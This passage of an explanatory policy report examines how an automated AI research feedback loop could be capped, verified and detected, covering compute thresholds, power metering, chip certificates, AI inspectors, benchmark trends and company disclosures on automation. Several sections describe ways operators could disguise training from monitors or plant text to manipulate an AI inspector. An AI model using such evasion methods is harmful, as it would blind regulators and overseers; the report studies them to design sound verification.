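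The revenue tests in California and New York don't go this far, because they apply on top of the compute test. A company that earned billions from models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations wouldn't be a frontier developer. Revenue is also a bad guide to which companies are most likely to keep their systems internal. Without other income, Safe Superintelligence would escape the heavier duties at least until it released its first product, however large its training runs became. A developer that stopped selling its models to concentrate on research could lose its "large" status after a year or so, just as its internal work became more important.

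New York's act, as first passed, used the cost of compute to decide which developers it covered, but lawmakers agreed to replace that test with the $500 million revenue requirement, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new test is identical to California's. Matching rules are simpler for companies that operate in both states, but a test based on compute costs would have been better at covering a rich developer with few sales.

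A threshold on research spending would catch such a developer too, and it could include the experiments and inference that training totals leave out. But if a company moved chips it already owned from serving customers to research, its spending might hardly change. A spending rule would have to put a price on the company's use of its own compute, or it could miss even the largest expansion of research in the company's history.

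Revenue and spending don't measure how fast software is improving, so thresholds based on them would still miss software progress above the cutoff unless regulators added further requirements. Such thresholds do give a regulator a reason to ask about all of a company's research, whereas a threshold for models leads to questions about one model at a time.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the strongest reporting and auditing duties should probably apply to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI R&D capability, or exceed a set level of it. This trigger is more closely tied to the danger than training compute is. The developer of a small, efficient model that excelled at AI research would be covered, however little compute was used to train it. A developer above the threshold could also face new duties as its systems improved, so repeated tests would give at least a rough indication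 of how fast they were improving.

To find out whether a threshold based on AI R&D capability applies to a company, someone has to test the company's internal systems. Compute and revenue thresholds don't require this, which is much of their appeal to lawmakers. California's annual review has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. AI R&D capability does badly on all three criteria. A workable law might use compute, spending or revenue to decide which companies to test, and use the test results to decide what each company has to do.

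## Could control over existing chips still limit the feedback loop?

Even a software-only intelligence explosion depends on the chips a developer already has, because the AI systems doing the research and their experiments both run on them. A government or cloud company that could restrict the use of those chips could slow the feedback loop without understanding the software. Such control would go further than a compute threshold, which places duties on a developer but doesn't stop it from using its chips.

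### What a cap on research compute would do

The equation for a fully automated loop, dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), gives a rough idea of the effect. The constant c depends on how many chips the company gives to research. With a tenth of the chips, it can run a tenth as many AI researchers, and c falls by a factor of 10^λ. If λ is 1, as in the toy model, every stage takes ten times as long, so the accelerating case would take 80 months instead of eight. If λ is only 0.5 because researchers often duplicate each other's work, the same cut slows progress about threefold.

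A cap doesn't change r, though. A loop that would have accelerated on all the company's chips still accelerates under the cap, only later. To hold the growth rate steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap as better software let each chip run more researchers. With an r of 1.5, that means a cut of about a fifth every time software quality doubles. (If experiments also depend heavily on compute, a cap would slow progress more than this.)

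Such a cap would affect most of what a leading developer does with its chips. Leading companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve the public, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank Institute for Progress.

### Export controls and purchase records

Export controls affect how many chips a developer has when the loop starts. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that American models are about eight months ahead. If a Chinese developer started a loop with the same software as an American developer but a tenth of the chips, it would progress several times more slowly.

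The American advantage in producing AI computing power is even larger, at 50 to 100 times. Fist and colleagues attribute the difference to approved sales, smuggling, chip factories that may supply Chinese front companies, and cloud services. The White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

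Fist and colleagues want the US export control agency to keep a registry of AI chips, and they support a bill that would require checks on where chips are. Neither measure would restrict an American company that uses its own chips at home. A registry would show who bought how many chips, and a location check would show that a chip was still in the right country, but neither would reveal that its owner had moved it from customer service to research. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to cut it off.

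Purchase records are still useful to an inspector, who can't check how a company uses its chips without knowing where they are.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Fist and colleagues describe four verification methods and consider none of them mature. Even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology.

Power metering is the simplest way to check how existing chips are being used. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. Inference usually draws less power and draws it more evenly. A meter could reveal roughly what kind of work a data centre is doing, without reading any code or data. Inspectors would need access to the power cables and a tamper-evident enclosure for the meter, but they could arrange both in an existing building. It is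 unclear whether the method would work against an operator who disguised its training.

Security features inside the chips could reveal much more. Some AI chips can already sign a statement about the code they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a stronger version in which the chip issues a certificate for every job. It would confirm which model, data and code produced a result while keeping all three secret. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing features to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

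But the company under inspection has physical possession of the chips, and current features probably wouldn't withstand a determined attack. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the sale, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

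Another approach is for the company to declare what its chips did and for a verifier to rerun a small random sample of that work on trusted chips to see whether the results match. Fist and colleagues compare this to a tax audit, where the chance of an inspection deters cheating even though nobody checks every receipt. The data centre would have to keep its models, data, code and intermediate results, and both sides would need a secure cluster for the reruns. Researchers still have to find ways to handle runs that don't repeat exactly and records that a company has faked.

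Recomputation also covers only the work a company declares. Undeclared work uses electricity too, so a power meter might reveal it, but power readings alone set only a weak limit on how much could be hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much energy Nvidia's A100 chips use for different kinds of calculation. An operator can run its declared work with less energy than the verifier expects and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to about 6%.

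Limiting the hidden share to six per cent would be a good result for a rule about giant training runs, but it is less reassuring for a software loop. Six per cent of the 20 million researcher-equivalents that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI could still be more than a million. Both numbers are very uncertain, but verification would probably have to be unusually precise to keep automated research small.

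The last method is an AI inspector. An AI system would read the company's confidential records, answer an agreed question, such as whether the company had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped. Unlike a power meter, it could in principle judge what a piece of research was for. But it would need access to the company's most sensitive files, and both sides would have to trust it. The company might also plant text designed to manipulate it. Fist and colleagues expect a constant contest between attempts to fool the inspector and defenses against them, and would rely on an inspector only alongside other methods.

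### Telling training from inference

Researchers can tell training from inference quite reliably when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running seventeen language models and twenty-five tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% across nine types of chip using the chips' built-in sensors, although an operator could fake those readings.

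Disguises reduced Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43% in the worst case. One disguise reduced Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to between 48% and 88%, but a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, so it didn't need to anticipate disguises. On a single H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But its accuracy depended on its recordings of permitted work. With incomplete recordings, one version raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, and another missed all 188 episodes without any sign that it was failing. An operator who secretly trained a model during the recordings could also prevent the monitor from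 detecting training.

At the rate Kimpson measured, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. So a verifier would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips at once, or put one meter on the whole building.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the single meter in a simulation. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Even with the most effective disguise they found, 87% of runs were detected within a day, and in small-scale training the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If this holds in real data centres, a company could sometimes hide a large training run, but it would need much more compute to do so. The method only works on training in which the chips run in step, and other repetitive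 work can cause false alarms.

### Telling research from everything else

Automated AI research includes both training and inference. An AI system that reads results and writes code is doing inference, and the experiments it starts may be training runs. Reinforcement learning combines the two, since the model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the successful ones. A verifier would learn nothing new from a meter that detected training in a research data centre.

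Kimpson's method has a further difficulty here because the verifier must record every permitted kind of work in advance. This may be practical for a data centre that serves a few models to customers, but a research laboratory starts new kinds of experiment all the time, and each could set off an alarm. The alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, so someone would still have to find out whether it was forbidden.

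A rule that allowed only inference would be easier to check, and it would block much of the feedback loop, since AI researchers couldn't train new models or test new training methods. They could still improve the code that runs existing models and the tools around those models. Some of those improvements would let the same chips run more AI researchers.

Separating AI research from work for customers is even harder. An agent that improves a company's training code and an agent that fixes a customer's website may be copies of the same model doing much the same computation, so their power use would probably look alike. A verifier would have to read what the agents were writing. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 suggest that software with access to the text can probably catch the obvious cases. But the company under inspection would control that text and have a strong incentive to disguise its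 research as other work.

The purpose of research may not be visible in the computation. A better way to make a model follow instructions could make the model both safer and more productive as a researcher. One of Fist and colleagues' sample agreements would permit reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make models better aligned with human intentions. They add that this condition "may be impossible to verify in principle".

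| Possible rule | What the verifier must establish | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| No large training runs | What kind of computation the chips are doing | Fairly good, if power metering works in real data centres |
| No use of a particular model | Which model the chips are running | Possible with secure chips or recomputation |
| No more than 10% of chips for AI research | What each copy of a model is working on | Poor without access to the content of the work |
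| Only training that improves safety | Why the company is training the model | Possibly none |

The rules that would be easiest to check are therefore also the least selective. Stopping all training would interrupt medical and safety research as well as dangerous research, while a rule that targeted only the software feedback loop would depend on the least developed verification methods.

### Proposals to cap or pause research

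In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues interpret pacing as moving chips and staff away from the riskiest research and towards safety work, new applications and customers. They warn that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because reliable international limits today would probably require large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns.

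Chan and colleagues propose a narrower measure that one government could carry out at home. Officials would work with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research workloads, and might limit how much capabilities could increase within a given period. This avoids some of the classification problem, because the company already knows which jobs are research and the government could punish it for lying. Fist and colleagues agree that domestic enforcement may be feasible without new technology. But the limits would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors that did not face them.

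Baker and colleagues consider agreements between states that don't trust each other. A verifier would have to establish that all declared work followed the rules and that no large undeclared work took place in known or secret data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in theory verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest.

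Baker and colleagues' plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An automated research workforce would easily use that many chips, but a fast loop might make most of its progress in less time. Many of its experiments would also be too small for the sensors to distinguish from measurement error. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the plan's technical layers until further research substantially improves them. They also leave open which rules would make AI safer, so someone would still have to define dangerous research in terms of models, data and code.

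Chan and colleagues cite this work when they call for verification tools to be ready before they are needed for an agreement. They also cite *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and *AI 2040* (2026), a much more ambitious plan from the AI Futures Project.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor's personal account, explains why the plan needs both countries. In the scenario, American analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone.

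Such a deal could be verified partly because most AI compute is in large data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report the plan's estimate that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project on smuggled chips would be too small to keep up with the declared projects, at least while those keep advancing. But a software feedback loop could run inside a declared data centre, alongside ordinary work. Rodriguez and Cox also list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the devices that engineers should build. If they worked, these kits would prevent training on existing chips, but AIs doing research could still use those chips to think and write code.

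Plan A also includes a way to punish cheating. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new computers, or the two could build data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new compute without bombing its territory. The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody worked out how to align superintelligence. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the plan, rejecting the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity.

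### Cost, confidentiality and abuse of power

Cost estimates vary with the method. Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, whereas replacing insecure chips might cost $120 billion. But Plan A's figure depends on equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Forgone research, including work that might have led to new medicines, would probably be a greater loss than the money. Fist and colleagues reply that frontier AI could still advance much faster than it does today even if its pace were controlled, and that the chips could do other useful work in the meantime.

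Companies and governments also worry that inspectors would steal their secrets. A developer's trained models and methods are very valuable to a rival, and a device installed to monitor chips could hide a function for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the same simple, open designs and physically restrict what the devices can transmit. For more detailed checks, a secure cluster could take in large amounts of confidential data and release only a verdict, such as whether the company had complied. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that making a data centre fully verifiable conflicts with protecting it against the most capable spies, because some verification equipment gives attackers another way in.

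The power to pause research could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers could slow every company except one it favours. The danger is greater when the same device can both inspect and disable a chip, since whoever controls the device could use it as a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the verifier see which chips have permission to run but not revoke that permission. They would also exempt small users. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and other countries could check the results, so there would be no single global regulator.

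These safeguards make abuse harder, but some of them also delay a pause. A verifier that can only observe has to convince someone else to act, and a rule that requires several governments to agree gives each of them a chance to stall. Such delays may be acceptable for a three-month training run, but a software loop could make several months' worth of progress while the governments were still debating an alarm.

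## What could outsiders observe while it was happening?

Power meters, chip certificates and recomputation work only if the company lets an inspector in. Without its cooperation, outsiders have to rely on what leaves the building, such as heat, equipment orders, job adverts, products and prices, although a government can also spy.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful list of fourteen indicators from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Three are broad abilities: finishing tasks that take people a long time, handling "messy" tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and learning new facts and skills on the fly. Four are benchmarks of AI research, ranging from engineering and running experiments to having ideas and directing a research programme. Outsiders can test these abilities unaided,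 but only in models they can access, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ideas or research direction.

The other seven indicators come from inside the company: how it divides its research spending, who it employs, how large a task it delegates to AI, which tasks remain for people, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, how fast its training methods are improving, and what its researchers think is happening. Outsiders can track employment to some extent through job adverts and public career profiles. They depend on the company or its staff for the rest, including the three company indicators that the workshop marked as especially valuable (the size of delegated tasks, the pace of improvement in training methods, and the researchers' impressions).

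The times in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the company announces nothing.

| Signal | What a software-only explosion would change | How soon it would show | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Almost nothing, because the chips are already installed and running | Possibly never | A busy data centre |
| Electricity use | Perhaps a smaller dip when customers are asleep | Days, for someone with the meter readings | Training or bulk jobs at night |
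| Chip purchases | Nothing at first | Only if the company later expands | Ordinary growth |
| Inference capacity beyond public use | A larger unexplained remainder | Weeks, if the estimates were precise enough | Spare capacity, testing, generating training data |
| Chip rental prices | A rise, if the company rents more chips | Weeks to months | Popular new AI products |
| Hiring and staff changes | Fewer junior engineers | Months | Cost cutting |
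| Publications | Fewer papers on training methods | Months to years | Commercial secrecy |
| Pace and price of releases | Larger jumps, lower prices, or a pause | The next release, or the one that never comes | Competition, or one very large training run |
| Public benchmark trends | A steeper line | After a release, and perhaps after several | One company catching up with another |
| Intelligence collection | Internal results and messages about them | Days with access in place, otherwise months or years | Boasting, one-off experiments, planted documents |

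### Why the data centre looks the same

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an infrared image gives a rough idea of how hard a data centre is working, but it can't show what the work is. If a company moves 50,000 chips from answering customers to running AI systems that do research, the chips may go on running the same model, and the cooling equipment gives off about the same heat.

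A meter on the building's electricity supply could record the rapid power swings of a training run, but a satellite's heat readings would blur them.

Customer demand roughly follows office hours, but AI systems doing research can run around the clock, so a company that moved its chips from serving customers to research might use electricity more evenly through the day. But it already has good reason to run training or bulk jobs when customer demand is low, which would even out its electricity use in the same way.

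Network traffic looks more promising, because answers to customers have to leave the building, while an AI researcher's notes can stay inside. But text uses very little bandwidth. Chan and colleagues' figure for OpenAI was 10¹³ tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is 40 terabytes a day, or an average of under 4 gigabits a second, which a single fast fibre link can easily carry. Data centres also move images, backups and training data, and most of this traffic is encrypted, so even someone who tapped the cables might not notice that half the answers had stopped.

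Images and electricity records are much better at showing a data centre's size. An analyst can use its power supply to estimate how many chips it could run, and so how much inference the company could do in total.

### Unexplained inference capacity

An analyst could then subtract the compute that customers appear to use and ask what the company is doing with the remainder. If the remainder is large and growing, the company might be using it to run an automated research workforce.

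The numbers below are illustrative. They assume a capacity of 10 trillion tokens a day, of which the public uses 7 trillion. They also assume that the analyst knows the capacity to within a factor of two and the public use to within a factor of 1.5, which probably overstates the analyst's accuracy. The last row uses Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day.

| | Smallest remainder | Central estimate | Largest remainder |
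|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (trillion tokens a day) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Public use (trillion tokens a day) | 10.5 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Remainder (trillion tokens a day) | −5.5 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Researcher-equivalents | None | 6 million | About 31 million |

So the same evidence fits a company with no spare capacity at all and one with 31 million AI researchers. Much better estimates would help less than one might hope. If the analyst knew both numbers to within 10%, the remainder would lie between 1.3 and 4.7 trillion tokens a day, which is still an uncertainty of 3.4 million researcher-equivalents in either direction. (Independent errors would usually cancel in part, so these are the extremes.)

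A company could also transform its research with far less. At the same rate, 10,000 researcher-equivalents, about the number of people working at all frontier companies combined in 2025, would use 0.05% of the capacity. If each needed a hundred times as many tokens, they would use 5%, still well within the error.

Total capacity is hard to estimate because it depends on the software as well as the chips. A more efficient model produces more tokens on the same hardware, and efficiency would be changing fast during a software-only explosion, so estimates would quickly go out of date. Public use is also hard to estimate, because even if a company published its number of users, the compute behind each answer would depend on which model produced it and how long that model reasoned.

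Watching for changes would avoid some of this, since an analyst who always overestimates capacity by half can still notice a sudden jump. But the company could easily hide the jump, even unintentionally. If it replaced its public model with a distilled version that needed half the compute, customers might not notice, and the company in the example above would free the equivalent of 3.5 trillion tokens a day.

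### Staff, papers, products and prices

A company that expected to automate its engineering might lay off junior research engineers and hire more research scientists. Toner and colleagues list this as a sign, but warn that it may come late if AI takes over the work quickly, because the company could sideline its human staff before it changed whom it hired or fired. Outsiders would also have to distinguish these staffing changes from ordinary cost cutting.

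Outsiders would learn even less from a drop in publications, because the leading developers have already stopped publishing most of what matters. Fist and colleagues contrast this with 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail.

Prices are harder to manipulate. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better AI makes each chip more valuable, so rapid progress in algorithms should raise chip rental prices. These prices have historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote in spring 2026. Todd acknowledges that popular coding agents could explain the rise, and a developer working on its own chips doesn't need to rent extra ones. Rental prices are therefore a better sign of an industry-wide boom than of a feedback loop inside one company.

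A model's price can also be evidence against an explosion. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came only two months after its previous leading model and was much better at hacking, which looked like an acceleration. But it also cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as evidence that it was about five times larger. Better software alone would more likely make a given ability cheaper.

Outsiders sometimes notice a new model by its effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos. But an AI that only improves its own company's training code leaves no such trace, because it doesn't act on the outside world.

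### Two benchmark trend lines

Benchmarks are the best public evidence on whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI combines scores from more than three dozen of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026 shows one clear change of pace, in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, and Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14.

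Fist and colleagues reported in August that the index showed no recent speed-up, and the September data show no second speed-up either. Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in June with 162.5 points, half a point above the trend line, and no model released by mid-August beat it. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, the trend did get steeper with its Mythos models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, explains that this version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. To look for a speed-up, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. For Mythos Preview, this ratio was 1.86 with the split at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the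 split at Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure that model precisely.

Todd thought at the time that the jump was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. He thought it less likely that models had learned general skills for long tasks or that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

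METR has since looked more closely, using unreleased models as well as public ones in its November assessment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's index had accelerated 1.9-fold. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, which counts against one of Todd's innocent explanations.

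But the measured acceleration is smaller when the evidence is closer to what the public can measure. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and Epoch AI's index of the whole frontier showed no speed-up as of September.

Both trend lines could be right. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled, as the public index shows. Each company sped up once, but the frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. This explanation fits the public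 data well, but it would look weaker if the frontier began to climb faster than 14 points a year with Anthropic in the lead.

The internal data are also open to more than one interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Two of the unreleased models on the chart were only 1.6 to 1.7 points better than public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

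### How late a public index would be

Even a real change of pace would take time to detect. Epoch AI's trend line predicts 168.0 points for a record-setting model released on 12 November 2026, but the 90% prediction interval extends to about 174. A model could therefore be six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, without being clearly unusual.

Suppose the pace had doubled on the day Fable 5 came out, and the company had released every improvement immediately. New models would have stayed inside the interval for about five months. At three times the old pace, they would have left it after about ten weeks, and at ten times, after about two weeks. Noise in the index could therefore hide a mild acceleration for most of a year, but it would hardly delay outsiders in detecting an extreme one.

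In an extreme intelligence explosion, the main delay would be the company's own decision about when to release, because outsiders can't test a model they can't access. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton summarise an interview with METR's Ajeya Cotra, who notes that companies choose when to announce scores and usually do so at a public launch. A company with a large secret lead could release products only slightly better than its competitors', and the public trend line would stay straight. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, but that would also require their cooperation.

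The tests are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Intelligence collection by states

Spies could obtain evidence that satellites and benchmarks don't provide, such as internal test scores, records of how a company divides its compute, or a message from a researcher whose team had handed most of its work to AI. Fist and colleagues want American agencies to collect information from Chinese regulators, AI executives and research leads, from the computer systems of AI companies and their suppliers, and from chip companies. They propose combining human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence in one organisation, and hiring private AI specialists to help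 interpret the results. Toner and colleagues also suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on foreign companies, especially those that don't take part in voluntary transparency.

An agency that could already read the right files might learn of a change within days. Building that access could take years, so an agency that started only after the loop began would probably be too late. Automation would leave fewer people to recruit as sources, but automated researchers produce enormous quantities of written records, which an intruder could copy.

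Stolen evidence would still be hard to interpret. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, with internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Even so, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. A foreign agency would usually have fewer documents and nobody to ask about them. Some documents might also be false, since Fist and colleagues recommend that American agencies help AI companies mislead industrial spies.

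An agency that worked out what was happening would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because it could lose its source by revealing what it knew. One government might therefore know about an intelligence explosion in another country for months while that country's public, and perhaps its officials, did not.

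## What have AI companies disclosed about automating their own research?

Governments that spy on an AI company may keep what they learn secret, so the public depends mainly on what the company publishes. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all voluntarily published figures on how much of their research AI now does. They disclosed less about how much faster the research goes.

### How much of the work AI does

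By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The share had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a slight underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary programs rather than people generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

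An engineer may still decide exactly what Claude should write, so the share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of who directs the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, therefore covers how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues' main result is that the proportion of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. In March, then, Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's code while people still closely directed 99% of the R&D work.

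OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the first of two reports with that title, estimated that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. The figure had been below 1 until June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who worked eight hours while four agents ran for 6.2 hours each would score 3.1. The measure counts running time whether or not the agents achieve anything. An agent stuck on a bug all night would raise the figure, and a new model that did the same jobs in half the time would lower it.

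The second report, which OpenAI published on 18 November, is more informative because it covers results. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes uneven results, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex inference code. That weakness matters for the software loop because better inference code is one way to run more AI researchers on the same chips.

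OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human help, and in the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully.

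At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

| Company | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of production code traced to Claude | January 2025 to May 2026 | Low single digits to over 80% |
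| Anthropic | R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | March to August 2026 | 1% to 26% |
| OpenAI | Agent running time per workday of human labour | Before June to mid-August 2026 | Below 1 to 3.1 |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | October 2026 | About 88% |

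### Why the figures can't be compared

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies because they measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, Anthropic's 26% is a share of its R&D work, and Google DeepMind's 12% is the share of code changes that needed no human steering.

OpenAI's figure could even fall while automation increased. Suppose its researchers have 1,000 tasks a month and give agents the 100 that look easiest, and the agents complete 46 unaided. The next month, the researchers give them 300, including much harder ones, and the agents complete 90 unaided. The success rate has dropped from 46% to 30%, but agents are doing almost twice as much of the work.

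The companies also use AI systems for much of the grading. Anthropic has Claude judge whether a coding session succeeded. For the success rates in its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so even its per-researcher figures might not be comparable with another company's.

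Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than a human researcher. It deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions where the researcher was about to take a detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point, then had another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, pick the better suggestion. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

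### Why automating most of the work might not speed it up much

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 80 days of the work instantly. People still need the other 20 days to choose the question, wait for an experiment and decide whether to believe the result, so the project goes five times as fast. Improving the automated part further can't make the project any faster, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

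| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Fivefold is the best case, because it assumes AI does the 80 days' work instantly. If AI did that work three times as fast, the project would take about 47 days, a speed-up of just over two. Writing 80% of the lines of code also takes up much less than 80% of the time. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so some of the time saved on writing goes into checking.

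The table also shows that the maximum speed doubles when automation goes from 80% to 90%, and doubles again from 90% to 95%. If automation rose steadily, progress would speed up only modestly for a long time and then very quickly. Not long before the rapid speedup, an outsider might see that a company had automated half its research but was moving at less than twice its old pace, and reasonably conclude that automation didn't matter much.

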